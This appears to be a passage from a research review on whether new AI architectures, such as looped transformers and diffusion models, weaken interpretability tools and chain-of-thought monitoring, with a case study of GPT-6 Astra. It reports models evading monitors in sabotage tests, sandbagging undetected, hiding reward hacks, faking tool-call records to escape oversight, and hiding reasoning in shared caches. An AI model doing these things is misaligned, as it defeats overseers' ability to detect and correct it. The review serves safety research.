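Looped transformers keep the attention heads and the residual stream, so most methods can run on them, but the logit lens has given mixed results. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied it to a model that repeats a group of four blocks. On the eighth pass, the lens often showed digits after each of the first three blocks, but after the fourth it showed unrelated words such as "weekend" and "classrooms". The lens works only where a layer stores information in a form that the output step can decode, which seems to happen at only some points in the loop. A researcher who looked only after the fourth block might wrongly conclude that the model was computing nothing meaningful.

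*Inside the Loop* (2026) combines several tools to reduce this risk. The researchers trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links from one number to the next. They used probes to find when each intermediate number became readable, and the logit lens to see what the model would answer if the loop stopped early. They then replaced the activations after a given pass with those from another prompt, to test whether the model relied on them. All three tools come from work on ordinary transformers. But researchers know in advance which intermediate results to look for in a task like this, and they usually won't in a frontier model.

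Interpretability methods need more adaptation for diffusion models. Many experiments measure behaviour by the next token, such as whether a reply to a harmful request begins with "yes" or "no". Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit a model that fills in many positions together. Steering does seem to work, since *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows that steering vectors can change whether such a model refuses a request.

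Barez and colleagues judge that at least a few techniques carry over beyond transformers, with varying success. They still see open questions about how recurrent states store information and how researchers can trace cause and effect from one state update to the next. These questions matter most for circuit analysis, the kind of method researchers have tested least outside transformers.

### Transfer between two transformers

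Interpretability researchers lose some of their work even when a lab trains a new transformer, though discussions of how far a new architecture would set them back often leave out this comparison. The loss is large for trained tools, and it can also affect findings.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting values. When each SAE had 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. This figure isn't directly comparable to the average correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues measured, because an average correlation also counts partial matches. Wang and colleagues also used an older type of SAE, which Paulo and Belrose found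 to be more stable.

The missing 70% may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information a model needs for its predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording, and different SAEs divide up the same information differently.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives a similar result for attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on the way to an answer. Matching the features of two SAEs one to one reproduced little of the graph (a score of 0.22). Writing each feature as a combination of several others raised the score to 0.57. Researchers therefore can't assume that a feature labeled "the deception feature" in one SAE has a counterpart in another.

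Attention patterns vary between training runs as well. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets. The intuitive solution is for a head to attend to the last bracket still open. Most of the trained models did not show this pattern, although they were at least 97% accurate. They also proved that a layer's attention can be almost random in a model that works well. This weakens one argument for keeping attention, because a visible attention pattern doesn't necessarily explain how the model works.

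Moving an interpretability tool to a different model requires translating between the two models' activations, which usually differ in length and always differ in what each number means. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map (plus a constant) to translate activations between small and large models of the same family. As a test, they ran the lower layers of Gemma 2 2B, translated the result, and finished the computation in Gemma 2 9B. The loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 9% to 4%.

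An SAE translated in this way was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting from it reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE on the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply transferred almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others.

Translation also works between different companies' models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 pieces of neutral text, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in both directions between each pair of models, for twelve cases in total. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of a probe made for the target model. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, a translated probe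 that kept 85% would score about 0.90. Steering vectors did worse in eleven of the twelve cases, and kept between 44% and 93% of their effect.

Qwen3.5 is a hybrid with linear attention in most of its layers, so the experiment incidentally compares architectures. Steering vectors kept at least 80% of their effect in only two cases, both for sentiment and both with Qwen as the target. Two cases are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that vectors transferred less well to the hybrid than to the other models.

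A probe can also become unreliable when a developer merely updates a model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) considers a developer that keeps an old probe and its alarm threshold after changing the model underneath. Suppose that harmless prompts get scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the alarm goes off at 3. About 1,350 of every million harmless prompts then trigger it. If the update raises every score by 1, the probe ranks prompts exactly as well as before and its AUROC stays the same, but the number of false alarms rises to about 22,750. The developer can detect this without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. (The paper assumes that a developer might leave a probe unchanged in this way, and doesn't show that any company has done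 so.)

A probe can fail on new kinds of text even when the model has not been updated. Google researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones. A developer therefore has to retest its probes regularly, even if it never changes architecture.

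### What a switch would add

Research skill seems to carry over best, although nobody has measured this directly. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer about 44% of the way up each model. When they later tested probes at ten depths, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over the concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in all three models. Paulo and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of both transformers and recurrent models. A researcher who has learned from transformers which layers to try first will therefore often be right about a hybrid.

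Developers have to make new interpretability tools for each newly trained model anyway, so changing the architecture adds little to that work. Making new probes takes little effort if the developer has kept the labelled examples, but the most detailed methods take much more. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that researchers use to trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with only 9 billion parameters.

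The extra work a new architecture requires is mainly adapting tools and rechecking findings. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to correct three operations for Mamba, and Kale and colleagues had to look for retrieval in a part of the model that transformers don't have. This work takes specialists months, but the field doesn't have to start over. However, a lab can release a model before the work is finished, and until it is, a monitor that covers only the attention layers could miss something without giving any warning.

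## How architecture limits reasoning that is not written down

Detailed analysis of a model's internals is slow, so reading a reasoning model's chain of thought is usually the most practical way to find out what it is planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that this works partly because of the transformer's architecture. If this is right, a new architecture could weaken an important safety method even if every interpretability tool worked just as well on it.

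### The argument for reading the chain of thought

The argument has four premises:

1. To produce one token, a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.
2. A longer chain of reasoning must pass through the text the model writes, because only the text carries results from late layers back to early ones.
3. The most dangerous things a model could do, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, require long chains of reasoning.
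4. People can understand the text, because pretraining taught the model to use words much as people do.

If all four hold, a monitor (usually another AI model) that reads the text can catch at least some of the reasoning behind a dangerous plan. The text serves as working memory, like the paper someone uses to do long division.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to use written reasoning as working memory from its tendency to think out loud. Models often write down things they don't need to, such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. This tendency helps monitors, but training could remove it. The need for working memory would remain unless a developer changed the architecture or made the network much deeper.

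### Objections to the premises

The limit on steps per token holds for ordinary transformers but can fail for looped ones. Huginn, a looped research model from 2025, can save memory by letting later passes through the loop overwrite the cached keys and values of earlier passes. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, LessWrong, 2026) gives an example with ten passes per token and room in the cache for five. The sixth pass overwrites the first, so the next token's first pass reads what the previous token computed on its sixth. Each token can then add about five passes to a hidden chain, which could reach about 5,000 passes over 1,000 tokens of meaningless filler. A developer can prevent this by giving each pass its own place in the cache, but outsiders usually can't check whether the developer has done so.

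Whether a model has to reason in text depends on how hard the task is for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this on questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had already answered correctly. They corrupted one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems and 40.9% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The difference remained when they compared the same kinds of corruption on easier and harder tests.

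This supports the argument for hard tasks, where it matters most, but also shows that the written steps may reveal little about how a model solves easy tasks. The models were small and are now old, and the experiment shows only that the text influenced the answer. A model might follow a planted mistake even though it could have solved the problem without writing anything.

Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The AI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026 tampered with their own transcripts, partly by faking records of the tools they had used. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike (2026) took this as evidence that a model needs less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than Arike had thought. A model doesn't have to work out a whole plan silently if it can first find a way to fake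 a tool call and then do the rest of its reasoning unmonitored.

The premise that people can understand the text is the most fragile, and keeping the transformer does not protect it. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not clear English, so the text could gradually become harder to read. Training can also teach a model to make its reasoning look safe. Developers have tried to avoid this by rewarding or penalising only the final output, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, because the output depends on the reasoning before it. Training then reinforces both. The paper also presents two countermeasures that reduced the problem.

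A model's written reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers (about 87.5% against 28.6%, by keyword count), so a monitor that reads only the answers would miss many of these acknowledgements.

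Young's results are strong evidence that the chain of thought is not a complete record of a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence against the argument from necessity, because a model can follow a hint without long reasoning. For tasks that do require written reasoning, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite stress tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor while still doing the task well. They expect that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

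### Opaque serial depth

Comparing architectures requires a more precise measure than "a limited number of steps." Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. The measure is not based on layers because a layer can contain several operations in a row, and designs differ in what they call a layer.

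They measure length by circuit depth, an idea from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, each of which takes at most two numbers. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which determines how long the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

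Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. The first round adds four pairs, the second adds the results in two pairs, and the third adds the last two numbers. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of four, with one round to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products, and one to apply the nonlinear function.

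Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth of f = the minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f, of the longest path

The size limit excludes a table of every possible input and its answer, which would be shallow but impossibly large. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

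| Model | Formula for a text of T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Lengthening the text from 1,024 tokens to the maximum of 131,072 raises the 12B model's bound by only 112, or 1.3%. Model size has a larger effect, but a 27-fold increase in parameters raises the bound only 2.6-fold.

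They also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically, though its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones calculated by hand. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture of experts that has a similar number of active parameters. The bound was 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the mixture of experts, and they concluded that mixtures of experts probably have less depth than ordinary models. Experts run in parallel, so adding more makes a model wider without making it deeper.

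However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The test model had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and its bound covered a text of only 512 tokens. The same program later gave the opposite ranking for two Gemma 4 models. According to Engels and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters has a bound of 21,235, while the ordinary model with 31 billion has a bound of 13,750. These figures are upper bounds, and they depend on how programmers wrote the code, so neither comparison settles the question.

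### A worked example

Counting each layer as one step makes the differences between architectures easier to see. Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Longest unwritten chain | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 | 60 |
| Transformer that runs 20 of its layers four times | 40 + 20 × 4 | 120 |
| Recurrent layers like those of an LSTM | 60 + 999 | 1,059 |
| Transformer that feeds its full hidden state into the next token's first layer | 60 × 1,000 | up to 60,000 |

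In an ordinary transformer, information can pass from an early token to a much later one, but each pass also moves it up a layer. In a model with 60 layers, information that has reached the top can continue only as a written token. Reasoning that is not written down is therefore limited to 60 sequential steps, however long the text is.

An LSTM layer also passes its state sideways to the next token, so a chain can move sideways 999 times as well as up through the layers, but it can't move down. In the last design, the top layer's result returns to the bottom layer at every token, so the chain can go through the whole stack 1,000 times. Meta's COCONUT works this way while it reasons.

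Hybrids such as Kimi K3 are much closer in depth to the ordinary transformer than to the LSTM, even though they carry a state from token to token. Their updates are simple enough for a circuit to combine in pairs, as it does when adding numbers, so 1,000 updates take about ten rounds instead of 1,000. Each round involves more work than an addition, so a hybrid is still somewhat deeper than a transformer with the same number of layers.

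### NLS depth

Opaque serial depth depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their version NLS depth, because it measures the distance between points rooted in natural language. A point where the model produces tokens counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

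- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or lists of internal numbers.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its internal state.

The tokens still qualify after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes them illegible in practice. This trade-off is deliberate, because a developer can calculate the NLS depth from its plans before training a model, but can only find out whether the text stays legible by training the model and checking.

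Sheffield and colleagues also allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets one gate do the work of several. For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's list of numbers and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340.

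They calculated Gemma 3 1B's depth more exactly. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to the nearest 512 tokens and have a depth of 73 each: 45 for attention and 28 for the feed-forward part. The other four attend to the whole text, which needs six more rounds of addition, so they have a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

The earlier hand-calculated bound for the same model was 4,490, so depth figures are comparable only if they were calculated using the same rules.

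By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. A developer could double its model's depth in a single release by looping the layers.

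An earlier version of the proposal, which Redwood Research posted in September, sorts other changes by their effect on depth.

| Change | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that garbles the text | None |
| Written notes or summaries that the model reads later | None |
| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderate increase |
| Looping the whole stack k times | k times as deep |
| Feeding hidden states back, as in COCONUT | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
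| Reasoning in newly invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Feeding back a blend of several tokens | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Storing internal numbers as long-term memories | Grows with each memory built on earlier ones |

The measure is known to overstate how much hidden reasoning some models can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep because each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalisation procedure with a depth of 100, which adds 12,200 in total. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could hardly hide any reasoning. Linear attention also makes Kimi K3 deeper than a standard transformer with the same number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this added depth somewhat worrying, but less so than if it came from extra layers. These distortions are small compared with the thousandfold increase that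 a design like COCONUT could bring.

### How transparent is DiffusionGemma?

How much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows depends on what counts as readable. For example, Google's diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, passes draft tokens from one revision of a passage to the next, along with blends of likely tokens' embeddings, which nobody can read directly.

DiffusionGemma's bound on depth is 608,016 if the blends count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on. The bound drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma's, if the blends count as readable. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, and with the usual 12 to 16 it would be roughly seven to ten times Gemma's.

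Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends carry hidden information. They changed each blend so that it kept specific information only about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on mathematics, programming and science questions, so it doesn't seem to need the rest. They then looked at which tokens remained in the blends as the model replied to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% matched the final token for that position or a nearby one, or were similar in meaning to one of these. Most of what the model passes on is therefore a guess about the text it is about to write.

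DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well in tests of monitorability, in which a monitor reads a model's output and tries to infer facts about how it reached its answer. But the answers in these tests were long enough to fill many 256-token passages, and DiffusionGemma writes the passages one after another, like an ordinary model. The tests could easily miss reasoning hidden within a single passage.

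One example suggests that such reasoning is possible. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor could have seen the 3 only in the intermediate drafts.

The evidence supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma as currently trained. Redwood Research's rule still classes the model as deep, because pretraining on human text doesn't give the blends a clear meaning. That is the safer choice for a rule that developers apply before training, since heavier reinforcement learning could teach a later model to use the blends for something other than guesses.

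### What depth cannot show

Depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be, but it doesn't show how much hidden reasoning a model does or whether any of it is harmful. A model may never learn to use the depth it has. Arike (2025) explains in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* that Huginn's developers adjusted its parameters using only the last eight passes through the loop. Arike expects this training to do little to encourage complex plans that begin in earlier passes.

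Models of similar depth can also differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. MBaert gave OpenAI's models chains of simple calculations and allowed no written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did about three times as well as the others, though OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Training, size or an undisclosed design feature could explain the difference.

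Depth also doesn't measure how much a model can do in parallel. A wide model can evaluate many options at once without a longer chain, and a swarm of agents that exchanged internal numbers instead of text could do far more hidden computation than one agent of similar depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the total computation that such a system can do without using text.

More hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily mean less written reasoning. Commenting on Arike's 2025 review, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-4 could solve problems in a single pass that GPT-3.5 could solve only by writing out its reasoning. People responded by giving GPT-4 harder problems, not by asking for less written reasoning. Arike agreed that the two kinds of reasoning might complement each other, but would still prefer the model that can do the least in a single pass, because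 it has less room to form a deceptive plan unseen.

Nobody knows how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 operations. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 involves about 400 operations, roughly four per layer. At that rate, the looped model in the worked example would have a depth of about 500, and the model that feeds its hidden state forward would have a depth of about 250,000. Only the second would exceed his threshold.

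Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such a threshold is far too generous. Experts on circuits told Irving that a limit on depth rules out much only if it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is hardly a limit. (Arike assumes that Irving meant hundreds of layers.) If Irving is right, even a modest loop would matter, and today's transformers offer less protection than the argument from necessity suggests.

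Developers therefore also need to measure monitorability directly. Korbak and colleagues recommend that they develop standard tests, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could return to an earlier version. Developers considering an architecture whose reasoning people can't read should weigh whether to proceed, and should explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing the chain of thought to users. Users who see it could report problems, but their complaints might push developers to train the chain of thought to look safe.

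## OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first frontier model reported to be a looped transformer, and OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Both pieces of news came out in the first days of September 2026, and many safety researchers feared that looping would make models much harder to monitor. OpenAI denies that the architecture caused Astra's decline in monitorability. The evidence so far suggests that loops can contribute to such a decline, but that other changes in Astra probably mattered more.

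### How recurrent depth works

Most public knowledge of recurrent depth comes from Huginn, the looped research model mentioned earlier, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two opening layers turn the text's embeddings into lists of numbers, e. A block of four middle layers then runs r times. Two closing layers turn the final result into probabilities for the next token. With R for the repeated block and C for the closing layers,

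s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for each pass i from 1 to r

output = C(s_r)

Each pass receives both e and the output of the previous pass, so the original text stays available however long the loop runs. The researchers varied the number of passes, r, at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the finished model would work with different values of r. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model produces any output.

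Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The repeated block has about 1.5 billion of the parameters, the opening and closing layers together have another 1.5 billion, and the embedding table has 0.5 billion. When the block runs 32 times, Huginn does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters (32 × 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 50).

| Test | Score with 1 pass | Score with 32 passes |
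|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, with written working) | 0.0 | 42.1 |

The first two tests offer four options per question, so Huginn's single-pass scores were little better than guessing. But these scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, because Huginn rarely trained with only one pass. The researchers also trained a version without the loop on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10% of the GSM8K problems and the version without the loop about 2%. Even this comparison favours the loop, because the looped model did far more arithmetic per token. The finished Huginn roughly matched the first OLMo 7B, an ordinary model that has twice as many parameters but needs much less arithmetic. Huginn is therefore good evidence that looping gets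 more out of a given number of parameters, but not that it saves computation.

### Why a loop is easier to adopt than a new kind of layer

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that recurrent depth appeals commercially because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. At 16 bits per number, Huginn's weights take up 7 GB, compared with 100 GB for an ordinary model that does the same amount of arithmetic. A developer can also sell one looped model at several prices by changing the number of passes. But looping mostly saves memory capacity. A large block doesn't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the chip usually has to reread the weights on each pass.

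A loop also needs much less new software than MiniMax's linear attention did. The server can store the keys and values from each pass as if they came from separate layers, so prefix caching and speculative decoding work much as they would in a deeper transformer. Every pass uses attention, so the model keeps the exact recall that attention-free designs lack, and training can still process all the tokens of a text in parallel.

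However, the KV cache is as large as the taller transformer's. This gives developers a reason to let passes share cache space, which can let a hidden chain of reasoning continue from token to token.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The Information published its report on 1 September, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours.

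| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Reported by The Information | Astra uses recurrent depth, which improved its performance |
| | The technique makes reasoning harder to monitor, though not necessarily by much in Astra |
| | Some people inside OpenAI are worried about it |
| Stated by OpenAI or its staff | Astra's depth of computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" |
| | Astra does not reason in neuralese |
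| | Astra is less monitorable than earlier models |
| Not public | Which layers repeat, and how many times |
| | Whether the passes share a KV cache |
| | Whether "depth" refers to one token or to a whole text |
| | The depth of GPT-4 itself |

Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. OpenAI answered further questions by pointing to his reply. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

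If Pachocki's limit applies to each token, the loop is modest. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have a depth of up to 200, which it could reach with 50 layers, 30 of which run six times. Huginn's loop multiplies its depth more than sixteenfold. OpenAI released Astra about three and a half years after GPT-4, and at the rate Sheffield and colleagues found for open models, ordinary growth could also have doubled the depth in that time.

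The limit reassured some people whom the report had alarmed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news "very bad if true", but afterwards described the increase in depth as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had written that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. His main concern was that OpenAI or others would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers, and a limit on one model doesn't rule that out.

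If the limit applies only to single tokens, Astra could also have a longer hidden chain that runs through a shared cache. Statements by OpenAI's staff make this unlikely. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that it had not come. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak was the first-named author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, and that Pachocki co-authored it. Both therefore know why recurrence across tokens matters, and their statements would be seriously misleading if Astra had it, but outsiders have no way to check whether it does.

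### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI's system card for Astra compares three kinds of monitor. One sees the chain of thought, another sees the model's actions and outputs, and the third, which OpenAI uses in practice, sees all of these.

The monitor given only the chain of thought caught less misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models, partly because Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves less evidence to check. This monitor's performance barely changed on some tests and fell most on tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. The monitor given only actions did better than before, and the combined monitor still worked reliably in most cases.

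Results were worse in tests where OpenAI gave the model a reason to avoid detection. Astra was the first OpenAI model to evade chain-of-thought monitors in sabotage tests, and in some of these tests it also evaded the company's internal monitors at a rate OpenAI called non-negligible. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, even monitors designed to detect this could miss it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if the model tried to hide it.

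Astra also had higher controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning text, such as to avoid a certain word. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

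More encouragingly, a monitor with full access always noticed when Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem that required written reasoning. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which supports the argument from necessity. However, the monitor knew what kind of task to look for. A model could also use written notes for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, so needing to write doesn't guarantee that the text will reveal the plan.

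The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. The hardest problems it could usually solve would take a person about 30 minutes, a time horizon far above the trend of earlier GPT models. AISI warned that this figure could be too high if the training data included similar problems, and it did not have enough time to finish testing Astra as an agent. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was reporting more broadly that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

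### OpenAI's explanation

Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architectural changes or to training that directly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, which blurs the line between text that it trains and reasoning that it leaves alone. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

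An earlier experiment supports the last point. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining budgets varied by a factor of 100. OpenAI trained them all with the same reinforcement learning and tested them with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. At similar levels of capability, a small model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. Larger models can therefore do more of their reasoning outside the text, even without a loop. But the larger models were also deeper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the other effects of scale. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

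Astra was more capable than earlier models, but how much more depends on the test. Raschka reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which combines logic puzzles with tests of generalisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On a broad index of coding work, Astra was among the best models but not far ahead of the others. General capability alone is therefore not enough to predict how much monitorability should have fallen.

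The rise in controllability is harder to explain as a continuation of earlier trends. In March 2026 OpenAI found that controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with more post-training. Korbak reports that in Astra it rose during reinforcement learning, so the training, or how the model responded to it, must have changed. Korbak also found that controllability and the ability to reason without text were strongly correlated across several generations of models, so the two may have a common cause.

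Evidence from Google shows that training can reduce monitorability without any change in architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an experiment from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, in which Google analysed a small run that trained on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks (cases where the model gamed the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the chain of thought from training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

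Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher controllability than any current model. Nobody has reported that it uses a loop, though Google doesn't publish its design.

OpenAI denies having put direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because training only on outputs can also change the reasoning that comes before them. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary between the two is becoming less clear.

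### The test of unwritten arithmetic

Some outsiders doubt OpenAI's explanation because Astra is unusually good at long calculations that it doesn't write down. The main evidence comes from LatentMathBench, a test of chained calculations. Each problem is a computer-generated list of simple steps, such as "b = b − d" followed by "d = a + 1", and the model has to give the final value of one variable.

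In the first version, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could before its success rate fell to 50%, and about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts. Repeated division, for example, makes some final values much more likely than others, so a model can often guess well without following every step. Two later versions used only operations, such as swapping two variables, that rule out the most obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still had the threefold lead mentioned earlier.

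Contamination can't explain these results, because the program generates new problems at random. Greater depth alone also can't easily explain them. If each layer did the same amount of useful work in both models, doubling GPT-4's depth would at most double the length of the calculation, not triple it. Either Astra uses its layers much better than GPT-4 did, or it has a longer hidden chain than Pachocki's statement implies.

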